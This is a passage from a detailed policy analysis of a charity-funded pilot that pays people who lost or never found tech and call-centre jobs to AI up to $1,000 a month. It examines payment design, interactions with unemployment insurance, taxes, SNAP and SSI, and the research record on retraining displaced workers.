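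The available evidence doesn't show whether the training and project work are compulsory. Salazar said the AI Dividend "combines cash with reskilling", in a remark that Moneywise reprinted, and he told Business Insider that the goal was to help participants find another job. Dean Grey is building a chatbot for newly unemployed people as part of the programme. All of this is consistent with optional training. If the project work were compulsory, though, the stipend would start to look like a low wage. At 20 hours a week, $1,000 a month is about $11.50 an hour.

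### What $1,000 a month replaces

The payment is flat, so it replaces a much larger share of lost pay for low earners than for high earners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* lists median pay of $44,770 a year for that occupation in May 2025. In business support services, the industry that includes call-centre companies, the median was $17.68 an hour, or about $36,800 for a full-time year.

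No official series covers junior programmers separately, so any figure for their pay is an estimate. According to WageDex, which republishes the Bureau's wage data, the lowest-paid tenth of programmers earned less than $57,710 in May 2025, and the median programmer earned $100,390. NACE's *Salaries Expected to Climb for Class of 2026 Grads Despite Flat Hiring* (2026), a survey of employers, projected an average starting salary of $81,535 for computer science graduates. Someone who came through a bootcamp, as many of Cort's students did, would probably start closer to $57,710.

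| Job lost, or never found | Monthly pay before tax | Share replaced by $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, business support firm | $3,065 | 33% |
| Customer service, all industries | $3,731 | 27% |
| Programmer, top of the lowest-paid tenth | $4,809 | 21% |
| New computer science graduate | $6,795 | 15% |
| Median programmer | $8,366 | 12% |

These shares apply only while the payments last. Over a full year, six months of payments replace half as much, or 13% for the typical customer service worker.

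The organisers could have paid a percentage of past earnings instead, as unemployment insurance (UI) does up to a cap. That would have sent the most money to the best-paid engineers and nothing to people who had never had a job. A flat sum is easier to defend in a pilot that admits both groups.

A payment of $1,000 a month won't cover the rent in most places. The median US rent with utilities was a little under $1,500 a month in 2024, according to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, so $1,000 pays about two thirds of it and leaves nothing for food or health insurance. The money goes much further for a participant who lives with parents or shares an apartment than for one with a lease in San Francisco. Chris Hughes, the Facebook co-founder whose Economic Security Project campaigns for guaranteed income, told OPB that $500 or $1,000 a month was not nearly enough to overcome the rising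 costs of housing and health care.

### Compared with unemployment insurance

A payment of $1,000 a month is about $231 a week. That is a bit more than half of the $400 a week that Cort's Union of the Future Unemployed used as the average UI benefit in its January planning document, and the official national average has lately been somewhat higher. UI benefits vary widely by state, however. The same document lists a weekly maximum of $235 in Mississippi, almost the same as the AI Dividend, and $1,104 in Massachusetts.

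Unemployment insurance (UI) usually pays more per week than the AI Dividend but stops sooner. A full 26-week claim at $400 a week comes to $10,400, less than the AI Dividend pays in a year. *AI job disruption is here* (Munis, 2026) reports that some states, including Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina, have cut the maximum to 12 weeks, which would come to $4,800 at the same weekly rate.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a Columbia University professor who worked in the Labor Department under President Biden, told Munis that UI was meant to replace half of a worker's wages but in many states replaces 30% or less. If a customer service worker on the median wage in a state that replaces 30% could keep both UI and the pilot payment in full, she would have 57% of her old pay for the first 12 or 26 weeks and 27% after that.

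Many of the people the pilot is meant for would get no UI. New graduates and some people returning from parental leave lack the recent earnings that states require. Most freelancers don't qualify because the system covers employees, whose employers pay the tax that funds it. Regular benefits also run out well within a year, so recipients who had been looking for work for more than a year when the pilot began had probably used up theirs.

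Others never apply for UI. Munis cites official survey figures showing that nearly three quarters of unemployed people did not apply in 2022, and only about 55% of applicants received benefits. Roughly one unemployed person in seven was therefore getting UI. More than half of the non-applicants believed they were ineligible, and some surely were.

The same $1,000 could supplement a recently dismissed engineer's unemployment insurance and severance, or be the entire income of a graduate who has neither. Judging by Cort's description of the first intake, the graduate's situation is probably more common in this pilot.

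### How long the losses last

Losing a steady job can reduce a person's earnings for many years. The classic study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during a mass layoff. Compared with similar workers who kept their jobs, the displaced workers were still losing about 25% of their former earnings six years later.

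Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) looked at the whole country over a longer period in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*. They studied men with at least three years in a job at a larger firm, and added up 20 years of lost earnings, counting later years for less. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous pay if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

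US unemployment was 4.3% in the spring of 2026, so the lower figure, a loss of 1.4 years' pay, is more relevant. For a worker earning $44,770, that is about $63,000. A full year of the AI Dividend would cover less than a fifth of that loss.

These studies describe established workers, but some of the pilot's recipients have not yet started a career. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), by Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, covers Canadian men who left college during recessions. A typical recession lowered their starting earnings by about 9%. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten. Many caught up by moving to better employers, which might be harder for a programmer if AI keeps the whole field from hiring beginners.

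Payments for six or 12 months are far too short to compensate people for losses of this kind, but they can keep people housed while they look for work or train for something else. The length is better judged by whether it allows enough time for that. Salazar told Business Insider that without support participants "could fall into permanent unemployment". Hertel-Fernandez thought a short benefit might suit someone looking for a similar job in normal times, but would be much harder to use for retraining into another industry or occupation.

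### What longer support does to the search for work

People who receive more generous unemployment benefits stay out of work somewhat longer. This happens for two different reasons, and the difference between them is very important for the AI Dividend.

Benefits give people cash, so someone with no savings doesn't have to take the first bad job to pay the rent. Benefits also stop when the person starts work, which makes a job worth less to them. Raj Chetty (2008) separated the two effects in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*. If *s* is how hard someone searches, *b* the unemployment benefit, *A* cash that the person keeps whether or not they find work, and *w* the wage, then

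∂*s*/∂*b* = ∂*s*/∂*A* − ∂*s*/∂*w*.

An extra dollar paid only to jobless people has the same effect on their job search as giving them an extra dollar whether or not they find work, and taking a dollar off their wage if they do. The effect of the unconditional dollar is called the liquidity effect. It is mostly beneficial, because it lets people search for as long as they would have chosen to if they had savings. The dollar off the wage is a penalty on working. Chetty estimated from US data on unemployment spells, household wealth and severance pay that the liquidity effect accounted for about 60% of the extra time people spent out of work because of benefits.

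If the AI Dividend continues after a recipient finds a job, only the liquidity effect remains. If it stops, both apply.

Severance pay is the closest thing to a test of unconditional cash for people who have lost jobs, since they keep it however soon they find work. In Austria, workers with at least three years in a job qualified for a lump sum worth two months' pay, while those just short of three years got nothing. In *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (2007), David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber compared people on either side of that cutoff, using records of more than half a million job losses. The severance pay lowered the rate at which people found jobs by 8% to 12%. A separate rule that extended unemployment benefits from 20 to 30 weeks lowered it by 5% to 9% during the first 20 weeks. Neither led to noticeably better jobs.

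For example, if a recipient has a 10% chance of finding work each month, a reduction of a tenth would make that 9% and lengthen the average search from ten months to about eleven. The AI Dividend's $12,000 is a little over three months' pay for a typical customer service worker and under two months' starting pay for a computer science graduate, so the Austrian sum is a reasonable comparison. But the Austrians received theirs at once, and most could also claim unemployment benefits.

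The evidence on whether a longer search leads to a better job is mixed, and the effects are small either way:

- In Germany, workers who lost a job just after turning 42 could claim benefits for 18 months instead of 12. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2016), in *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits and Nonemployment Durations on Wages*, found that they stayed out of work about a month longer and took slightly lower pay. They estimated that each additional month without work cut the wage people were offered by about 0.8%.
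- In Austria, benefits lasted 39 weeks instead of 30 for workers aged 40 and over. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber (2017), in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, found that those just over the line were out of work only about two days longer, and their new jobs paid 0.5% more.

Nekoei and Weber's explanation is that support lets people hold out for better employers, but time out of work makes them less attractive to hire, and either effect can be larger. This is a reason to doubt that the pilot's cash alone will move many people into much better jobs. The evidence on harm is fairly reassuring, since six more months of benefits kept the Germans out of work for only about one more month.

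### Dividing a fixed sum

Excluding staff costs, $300,000 would fund 300 monthly payments of $1,000. The organisers could pay that amount to 25 people for a year or 50 people for six months, or they could pay 50 people $500 a month for a year. They could also pay 12 people $2,000 a month for a year, which would cover the median rent and replace 54% of a customer service worker's median pay.

Paying fewer people more makes sense if the aim is to prevent serious harm, because covering half of someone's overdue rent may not stop an eviction. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made a related argument to Business Insider that public money should go to those who need it most, through well-designed means testing. Smaller payments to more people are better if many applicants have other income and need only a little more to keep looking for work. They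 would also let the organisers see a wider range of cases.

The organisers could tell from participants' budgets whether they had set the wrong amount. The payment is too small for people who keep falling behind on rent or drop out of training to drive for a delivery app. It is too large, or is going to the wrong people, if several participants are saving most of it while people on the waiting list are losing their homes.

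The evidence favours payments lasting closer to a year for people who are changing occupation, but six months may be enough for someone with recent experience who wants a similar job. Six months is clearly too short if many participants receive their last payment halfway through a course or a round of interviews. If most are earning their old pay again by the fourth month while others are still waiting for a place in the pilot, a year is too long.

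Paying everyone for six months and renewing the payments only for those who still have no job would bring back the penalty on working. A participant who received an offer in month five would lose $6,000 by accepting it before the renewal. Salazar's "between six and 12 months" could describe this arrangement, or simply different terms for different people. It would be better to fix each person's term at entry, with longer terms for those likely to need more time to find work.

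### Monthly payments or a lump sum

Monthly payments suit monthly bills, and they protect people from running out of money early in a job search of unknown length. They also let the organisers start paying before they have raised the full amount, which matters to a charity with enough money to pay 50 people for six months.

A lump sum is better for expenses that come all at once, such as rent arrears, a deposit in a city with more jobs, or the fee for a nursing assistant course. Cort has said that some participants may need to leave tech for health care or the skilled trades, where workers often have to pay for training in advance. A compromise would be $3,000 at the start and about $818 in each of the next 11 months, for the same total of $12,000.

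If participants on monthly payments take out expensive loans in the first weeks against money they know is coming, they needed more of it sooner. With a lump sum, the warning sign is participants who have nothing left in month four and are still looking for work.

### When a recipient finds work

Stopping the payments when someone finds a job leaves more money for people still out of work, and donors may find that easier to support. But it can make taking a job barely worthwhile. A participant who loses the AI Dividend by accepting part-time work at $1,200 a month gains only $200 a month, before tax and bus fares. If she took a full-time job at a call-centre company instead, losing the payment would be like a 33% tax on her wages.

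The problem is worst for people who return to work through short contracts or part-time jobs, as many do, and particularly for freelancers, who may have no clear date on which they become "employed". The rule is doing harm if participants turn down small jobs, ask employers to delay their start dates or stop telling the organisers about work.

Some programmes have gone further and paid people for finding a job. In an Illinois experiment in the mid-1980s, officials offered randomly chosen UI claimants $500 if they found a job within 11 weeks and kept it for four months. *Bonuses to Workers and Employers to Reduce Unemployment* (Stephen Woodbury and Robert Spiegelman, 1987) found that the offer shortened claimants' time on benefits by just over a week, with no sign that they had settled for worse pay.

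Continuing the payments for the full term avoids the penalty and helps people whose new job pays much less than the old one, which research on displaced workers suggests will be common. But some money will go to people who no longer need it. For example, an engineer who finds a $100,000 job in month two would still collect another $10,000. If that happened often, the organisers could stop payments perhaps three months after someone starts work, or continue them only while the new wage is well below the old one. The second option resembles the wage insurance in *Resilient by Design*. *Resilient by Design* also varies the kind of support with the state of the job market, offering insurance that encourages a return to work if joblessness is brief and an income guarantee if it lasts.

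The pilot will pay at most 50 people for a year or less, so the simplest rule is probably to keep paying them whatever happens, as the March announcement implied. The organisers would still need to tell recipients this at the start, because someone who isn't sure whether a job will end the payments may turn down work to keep them.

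## Paying recipients without reducing their benefits

A recipient keeps the whole $1,000 a month only if the payment doesn't raise her taxes or lower her public benefits. Tax and benefit rules define income differently, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can treat a charity payment as a tax-free gift while a food assistance office counts it as income. The organisers of the AI Dividend do not appear to have published anything on taxes or benefits. How much participants lose depends on general rules, many of which vary by state.

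### Federal income tax

Federal law taxes income from any source unless an exclusion applies. The relevant exclusion is for gifts, which the Supreme Court defined in *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960) as transfers made out of "detached and disinterested generosity". Money paid mainly out of moral or legal duty is not a gift.

A charity's help for people in need usually passes this test. In a letter about grants for adoption costs, the IRS (2006) explained that a charity's payment is generally a gift if the charity makes it in response to a person's needs and isn't obligated to pay. The charity doesn't have to report such payments.

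The IRS (2024) was more cautious in a letter to Senator Brian Schatz about a charity-funded programme of monthly payments. It wrote only that the payments "may be excludable" as gifts. Otherwise they would be taxable and might count as self-employment earnings. The public copy redacts who the recipients were, so it is hard to tell how similar that programme was to the AI Dividend. A charity that wants certainty can ask the IRS for a private letter ruling on its own programme, but nobody has reported that the Fund did so.

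The AI Dividend's payments are probably gifts if they go to people in hardship and the organisers ask for nothing in return. The case for treating them as gifts would be weaker for a participant with a large severance package. It would also be weaker if an AI company gave money specifically for its own former staff, because the payments would then look like severance.

If the payments were taxable, a single person with no other income would still owe no income tax on $12,000, which is below the 2026 standard deduction of $16,100. But if the payments counted as self-employment earnings, she would owe about $1,700 in Social Security and Medicare taxes. The Fund would also have to report taxable payments to the IRS. The reporting threshold rose from $600 to $2,000 a year in 2026, according to Weissman's *Tax Bill Changes 1099 Reporting Thresholds*, and even six months of full payments would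 exceed it.

### Unemployment insurance and health cover

Unemployment insurance (UI) has no means test. States reduce it when a claimant earns wages, and often when she receives severance pay or a pension, but generally not when she receives a gift, so a recently laid-off engineer can usually collect both UI and the AI Dividend. She still has to be available for work, and a full-time course could make her ineligible unless the state has approved it. Each state writes its own definitions, so it is safest to ask the state agency before the first payment arrives.

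Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, uses tax rules to measure the income of most adults under 65. Subsidies for private insurance bought on the public marketplaces also use tax rules, so a tax-free gift doesn't affect either. Medicaid for older and disabled people has stricter rules, and regular cash gifts can count as income.

A 2025 law creates a separate problem for participants who are out of work. From January 2027, states that have expanded Medicaid must generally require adults in the expansion group to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, although some states may get more time to comply. The organisers could find out whether a participant's state would count the pilot's training towards those hours.

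### Food assistance

Participants are more likely to lose benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps. State offices must count all cash income unless federal rules exclude it. Those rules, published online in the eCFR's *Income and deductions*, let offices ignore need-based charity donations only up to $300 a quarter, while the AI Dividend pays up to $3,000 a quarter.

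States can avoid this limit by excluding from SNAP income calculations the kinds of income they already exclude for cash welfare or certain Medicaid groups. They cannot exclude wages or regular payments from government funds this way, so a privately funded pilot has an advantage over a city-funded one.

California uses this option. Its food assistance programme, CalFresh, does not count a guaranteed income payment if any of the money comes from outside government, according to Legal Services of Northern California's summary, *New rule for CalWORKs treatment of guaranteed income*. *3420 Income*, part of the Georgia Department of Human Services' SNAP manual, includes the $300 limit for private charity. Pennsylvania officials assess each pilot separately.

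Some participants will lose SNAP however the payment is treated. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026) describes a time limit that Congress widened in 2025. Adults under 65 who have no disability and no child under 14 can get only three months of benefits in three years, unless they spend at least 20 hours a week in work or an approved programme. People drawing UI are generally exempt, but a single programmer whose UI has run out could lose her food assistance in the fourth month. The pilot's projects would prevent this only if the state recognised them as a work programme.

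### A household in Georgia

Consider an invented case of a mother in Georgia with an eight-year-old child, which exempts her from the time limit. She works 60 hours a month at $15 an hour, for $900, and pays $1,200 for rent and utilities. Without the AI Dividend she gets the maximum SNAP benefit for two people, $562 a month. Now suppose Georgia counts the whole $1,000 and applies the federal income limits for the year to September 2027:

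1. Her total income is $1,900, below the gross limit of $2,345 for two people.
2. The office deducts 20% of her wages ($180) and a standard $217, which leaves $1,503.
3. It then deducts the part of her housing costs that exceeds half of that figure, up to a maximum of $769. In her case this is $1,200 − $751.50 = $448.50.
4. Her net income is therefore $1,054.50, below the net limit of $1,804. SNAP rules assume that she can spend 30% of it on food, or $317 after rounding up.
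5. Her new benefit is $562 − $317 = $245.

She loses $317 in food assistance, so the $1,000 payment leaves her $683 better off. If Georgia exempted the payment, she would keep all of it, as she probably would in California. The difference is $3,804 over a year.

The loss depends heavily on what else she has coming in:

| Other monthly income | SNAP without the payment | SNAP if all $1,000 counts | Gain from the $1,000 |
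|---|---|---|---|
| None | $562 | $557 | $995 |
| $900 in wages | $562 | $245 | $683 |
| $1,400 in UI | $389 | $0 | $611 |

If she has no other income, she loses almost none of her SNAP benefit because the deductions offset nearly the whole payment. If she also receives $1,400 in unemployment insurance, her total income of $2,400 exceeds the gross income limit and she loses SNAP altogether. A higher state limit would hardly help, since the formula would give her at most the $25 minimum benefit.

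People who work on these pilots often estimate SNAP losses at 30 cents per counted dollar, which is accurate for someone whose housing deduction stays the same. For the mother with a part-time job, each extra dollar also shrinks the housing deduction by 50 cents, so she loses 45 cents of SNAP per dollar once her income exceeds her deductions.

She could be better off paying some tax on the payments, because taxable income could qualify her for subsidised health insurance. Georgia has not fully expanded Medicaid. Her wages are too high for its ordinary coverage of parents, and she works less than the 80 hours a month required by the state's limited programme for other low-income adults. Her $10,800 a year is also below the poverty line, the usual minimum for marketplace subsidies. If the payments are gifts, they don't count towards that minimum. If they were taxable, and all 12 fell in one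 calendar year, her income would be $22,800, just enough to qualify.

### Disability income and housing aid

The largest losses are in Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for disabled and older people with very little money. After the first $20 a month, regular cash gifts reduce SSI dollar for dollar. The maximum federal benefit for one person in 2026 is $994 a month. If someone receiving that amount joined the AI Dividend, the $1,000 monthly payment would reduce her SSI to $14, leaving her with $1,014 a month, $20 more than before.

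Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), which disabled workers earn through past contributions, has no such test for gifts. Even so, people on either benefit may be unwilling to risk losing it. Abt Global reports that in the guaranteed income pilot in Stockton, California, they were more likely to turn down the money because qualifying for disability benefits is notoriously hard.

Tenants with federal housing aid usually pay about 30% of their adjusted income in rent, so counting a $1,000 monthly payment as income could raise their rent by up to $300 a month. The rules on whether to count it are less settled than for SNAP. California asked the federal housing department to exempt payments from its state-funded pilots, and the department refused but listed other ways to exempt them, according to LSNC's *Treatment of income from Guaranteed Income Pilot Programs for various program*. Housing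 agencies can also exclude income that won't recur in the coming year, which might cover a payment with a fixed end date. A participant with a housing voucher should get the local agency's answer in writing.

### Waivers, counselling and compensation

Organisers of earlier pilots, including the Fund for Guaranteed Income in Compton, worked hard on these problems. Soon-Shiong told Capital & Main in *Compton Fights Inequality With Universal Basic Income* that the Compton Pledge had obtained government waivers where it could. For other cases, it had set up a "hold harmless" fund to repay people for benefits they lost by taking part.

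In 2022, a California county that wanted a waiver from the state's cash welfare rules had to submit a full plan, a research plan and an ethics board's approval, according to LSNC. In 2023, California dropped the requirement for individual approval for CalFresh, and in 2024 it issued guidance exempting all guaranteed income from cash welfare rules. That exemption is now in the California Welfare and Institutions Code. Los Angeles County DPSS, the county's welfare department, already exempts Breathe, a privately funded programme that paid 1,000 residents $1,000 a month for three years.

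*Making Every Dollar Count* (Drew, 2024) reports that organisers in Illinois secured a state law to protect participants' benefits, but that SSI and a nutrition programme for mothers and young children remained difficult to protect. States can't change SSI rules. The Social Security Administration waived some of them for a trial with cancer patients that runs from 2023 to 2030, but that trial is a formal research project with the University of Pennsylvania. A 50-person pilot would probably struggle to get similar waivers in time.

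State officials also need to know that a pilot exists. Pennsylvania officials prefer to work with organisers before a pilot starts, so that they can explain how it will affect benefits and brief the county offices. The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *What is a GI program?* (2026) lists the pilots the department knew of in June, some with only ten participants. The AI Dividend is not listed, but it may have no recipients in Pennsylvania.

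For the AI Dividend, whose recipients may live in several states, individual counselling is probably more useful than a campaign for waivers. Before someone accepts a place, a counsellor could list every benefit the household receives and work out how $1,000 a month would affect them, as in the Georgia example. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has built a tool for this. The participant can then decide whether to accept, and should get an award letter stating the amount, end date and source of the money. California counties accept such letters as proof, and a statement that the money is private can settle the CalFresh question. For 50 people, the work might take one person a few weeks.

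A hold harmless fund can cover the remaining losses, but its payments can reduce benefits further if the state counts them as income. Suppose the Fund sends the Georgia mother another $317 to replace her lost SNAP. Her SNAP then falls by a further $142. If the Fund keeps adding cash to close the gap, her income passes the gross limit, she loses SNAP entirely, and the Fund must pay her $562 a month to replace it. Paying $317 of her other bills directly, such as car insurance, would avoid this, because SNAP offices ignore money that an outside organisation pays to a third party if it doesn't owe that money to the household.

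### How the money arrives

In Compton, recipients could choose direct deposit to a bank account, Venmo, PayPal or a prepaid card. The last three helped people without bank accounts. The Fund has not made public how it delivers the AI Dividend. Dean Grey mentioned monthly cheques, but that may have been a figure of speech.

Other programmes offer fewer choices. In Her Hands, which serves women in Georgia, pays by direct deposit or prepaid debit card but not through payment apps, according to Appalachian State University's *InHerHands Financial Services Brief* (2026). Recipients can still have the deposit sent to a Cash App card. Apps are convenient, but a recipient who gets locked out of her account could miss a rent payment. The apps are unlikely to create tax paperwork, because they have to report payments for goods and services only when these exceed both $20,000 and 200 transactions a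 year, as the IRS (2025) confirmed.

The timing of payments can matter more than the method. SNAP offices treat a one-off lump sum as savings instead of income, and most states no longer have a savings limit for SNAP. So the Georgia mother might lose no food assistance if she received $12,000 in a single payment. In one phase, In Her Hands let women choose between $1,000 a month for 36 months and $8,000 at the start followed by $800 a month. The second option would protect the $8,000 in the same way.

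Paying someone on SSI $3,000 every three months, instead of $1,000 a month, would eliminate roughly one month's benefit rather than nearly all of three. But the recipient would have to spend the money quickly, because SSI limits savings to $2,000. The Compton Pledge paid at least one recipient $1,800 every three months.

### If payment came to depend on the projects

Participants in the AI Dividend build projects as well as receiving cash. If they had to build something to get the next payment, the money could count as pay, an issue most guaranteed income pilots don't face. Nobody has reported such a requirement, and *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* refers to "project opportunities", which suggests that the projects are optional.

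The tax treatment of a payment depends on whether the organisers give it to meet a need or in exchange for work. Wood LLP, a law firm, describes a Massachusetts scheme that cut older residents' property taxes in return for community service. The IRS counted the tax cuts as income because the residents had to do the work to get them, even though the service was nominally voluntary.

Limiting help to a particular group of workers doesn't by itself turn it into pay. In *United States v. Kaiser* (1960), a union had given a striking worker food vouchers and paid for his room. A jury decided that this was a gift, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the verdict stand. The worker needed the help, and the jury could reasonably conclude that the union wasn't paying him to strike.

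The strongest evidence that the AI Dividend's payments are gifts would be that they continue when a participant stops working on her project. If they stopped then, or if the "up to $1,000" reported in May varied with hours worked, they would look like wages or a contractor's fee. Who uses the finished work would also matter, because a chatbot that What We Will relied on to advise its members would look more like a service to the organisers than a sample for a job application.

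The consequences would differ by benefit. A participant on UI would have to report the money as earnings, or the state could demand its benefits back. California could no longer exclude the payment from income for CalFresh, since states can't exclude wages. The mother in Georgia would lose less SNAP, $227 a month instead of $317, because 20% of earned income doesn't count. But if the IRS treated her as self-employed, she would owe about $141 a month in tax, which is more than the $90 difference in SNAP.

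The organisers could remove most of the doubt by stating in the award letter that the payments continue whether or not the participant does any project work, and by keeping to that.

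## Combining cash with training, mentoring and job search

Participants in the AI Dividend can also get training, mentoring and help finding work. People in the field call this combination "cash plus". Salazar argues for it on the grounds that people without money, especially those facing homelessness, find it very hard to invest in retraining. Whether the services add much to the cash depends on how good they are, and retraining programmes for displaced workers have a very mixed record.

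### What was running and what was planned

The most detailed description of the services comes from a participant, Dean Grey (2026). His *I'm an early participant in a UBI program* describes a short meeting every morning, weekly sessions with mentors, and pair programming, in which he and a more experienced engineer work on the same code. The organisers had planned much more, as described on What We Will's page from March and in the grant application that Cort's team made in January as the Union of the Future Unemployed.

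| Service | State of it in the spring of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mentoring and pair programming | Running by mid-May |
| Peer group | Running: participants discuss each morning what they are building and what is blocking them |
| Technical training | Running, with an unfinished curriculum |
| Projects | Under way, but no report of a finished one with real users |
| Job referrals and interview practice | Listed in March among services in development; no report of a placement |
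| Paid work for local businesses and city governments | Planned |
| Help with moving to health care, teaching, social services or skilled trades | Planned, though Cort has raised the possibility with the press |

Mentors could be in short supply. The January plan put two senior engineers on each project with four to six juniors. At that ratio, 50 junior participants would need between 17 and 25 mentors, but the team planned to recruit ten in its first year. Experienced laid-off engineers could fill some of the gap, and What We Will encourages its members on its page to teach each other.

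The roughly 270 Oracle workers probably received little training or mentoring. Bansal's June article describes the Slack channel and the fight over severance but mentions neither.

### Dean Grey's account

Grey has a university degree and worked mostly in management before he spent about four years in trucking. He saved up to attend Hack Reactor, a coding bootcamp where Cort has taught, and then joined a company that trained people for jobs with large clients. By the time he finished training, hiring had slowed. He waited about five months for a contract at the IT company Infosys, which ended without leading to further work.

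He sent out hundreds of applications afterwards and got a handful of phone screenings and two video interviews, neither of which went past the first round. He used up his savings and got by on gig work, temporary jobs, online surveys and, for a while, unemployment benefits.

Grey said the AI Commons approached him, so at least one participant may not have come through the public survey. He was behind on all his bills, and he said the payment let him concentrate on his résumé, his project and meeting people in the industry. He seems to have valued the routine and the company of others about as much as the money.

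His project, the chatbot for newly unemployed people, is meant to explain each state's unemployment rules, point users to help and eventually put them in touch with human advisers. Someone will have to check its answers before it has real users, because a person given the wrong filing deadline could lose weeks of benefits.

Grey's account appeared seven weeks after the first payments, when he had no job offer. It is good evidence of what the pilot offered one person in May, but weak evidence of whether the training works. His history is also hard to interpret. He had already completed a bootcamp and a second training course, and still could not get past a first interview. Perhaps he lacked a mentor and a convincing project. He may equally have had the skills for a junior job in 2021, but found that employers no longer wanted to fill such jobs.

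### Mentors and projects compared with video courses

Cort told Business Insider that people need more than video courses. She thinks they need a project, ideally with real users, and AI-related work experience to put on a résumé. She also thinks much of this takes in-person mentoring.

*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women in Technology* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) studied two programmes in Poland for women who wanted to move into tech. Both had more applicants than places, so the researchers assigned places at random and also followed the women who missed out. One programme paired each woman with an experienced professional as a mentor, and raised the share with a tech job after four months from 29% to 42%. The other helped women build a portfolio of work, cost about $15 per woman, and raised the share from 20% to 29%.

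Those are large effects for cheap programmes, and they lasted at least a year. But the trials took place before ChatGPT came out, when tech companies were hiring far more beginners.

Video courses can also be useful. In a later trial with people who had completed Coursera courses, Athey and Palikot encouraged a random group to post their certificates on LinkedIn. That group was 6% more likely to report a new job within a year. Most of the learners lived in developing countries, so the result may not carry over to American bootcamp graduates.

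Columbia University's *Free AI Career Training* describes a free AI course that looks a lot like what Cort has in mind, with mentoring and four projects based on real employers' problems. Its organisers advertise that 94% of graduates are employed, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have found work anyway. In the Polish trials, between 20% and 30% of the women who were turned away had tech jobs four months later.

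### What retraining did for earlier displaced workers

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest federal precedent because it also combined training with money to live on. Before 2009, workers in full-time training could draw payments for up to 104 weeks, and for another 26 if they needed remedial classes.

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), the economist Benjamin Hyman measured the effect of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that offered retraining and extended unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Some government investigators approved petitions more readily than others, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on who handled its case. Hyman used these differences, and records on 300,000 workers, to estimate that approval raised a worker's total earnings by $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared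 by the end of that period. He attributed the more lasting part of the gain to training rather than to the extra unemployment benefits.

The Labor Department's own evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), was much less favourable. It compared participants with similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment insurance, and found that the participants were still earning less in the fourth year. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites this result and three earlier evaluations in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* as grounds for ending the programme.

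Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Someone who spends two years in class loses two years of wages, and four years may be too short to earn them back. TAA participants may also have had worse prospects than the comparison group in ways that official records didn't capture. Hyman's design handles that problem better, so his estimate deserves more weight, but it combines the effects of training and extended benefits.

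The choice of course also matters. Barnette and Park (2020) found that TAA participants who trained for an occupation above their existing skill level earned $615 a year more than others straight after the programme, but were 1.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. Women gained $1,443, with no loss of employment. Differences between subjects were even larger among displaced workers at community colleges in Washington State. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005) estimated that a year of technical, maths or science courses raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women, while other courses had little or no effect.

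Help from a counsellor can benefit job seekers more than a training voucher, at least at first. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) describes a national experiment at 28 local job agencies in which one-to-one help with planning and job search raised people's earnings. Also offering them money for training made no detectable difference over 30 months.

### Programmes that train for one industry

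The best results come from programmes that choose an industry with vacancies, find out what its employers want and train people for those jobs. Per Scholas, a New York charity where Cort has taught, took part in two randomised trials of this approach.

The first covered Per Scholas and two other organisations. Sheila Maguire and colleagues followed 1,286 people for two years. *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (2010) found that people admitted by lottery earned about $4,500, or 18%, more in total than those who were not admitted.

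The second trial, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people to test programmes run by four organisations. Richard Hendra and colleagues (2016) reported in *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* that Per Scholas raised second-year earnings by about 26%. St. Nicks Alliance, which trained people in Brooklyn to clean up environmental hazards, produced no gain in earnings.

Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) examined WorkAdvance and similar trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* They found that the gains came largely from getting people into better-paid industries and occupations, not simply from getting more of them into work. The successful programmes taught skills that employers recognised, often with a certificate, and helped participants find jobs. They also screened applicants closely. In WorkAdvance, only about one in five passed the screening.

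The AI Dividend has adopted some of this, including mentoring and practical projects. It doesn't appear to have the most important part, a group of employers who are hiring and have said what they need. The way it selects participants may also make the training less effective. Per Scholas chose people who were ready to complete a demanding course, whereas the AI Dividend seems to favour people in urgent need. Choosing by need is right for the cash, but someone about to lose her home may have trouble attending a meeting every morning.

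In these trials, Per Scholas trained people for technical support jobs, such as repairing computers and staffing help desks, at a time when employers needed such workers. Its record doesn't prove that training junior software engineers makes sense today.

### Retraining people from jobs exposed to AI

In the newest research, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied how training has worked for people from occupations that AI could change most. They used records from the main federal job training programme, set up under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). They matched people in about 108,000 spells of training with similar people who received only job search help, and compared the two groups' earnings over the three quarters after each person left the programme.

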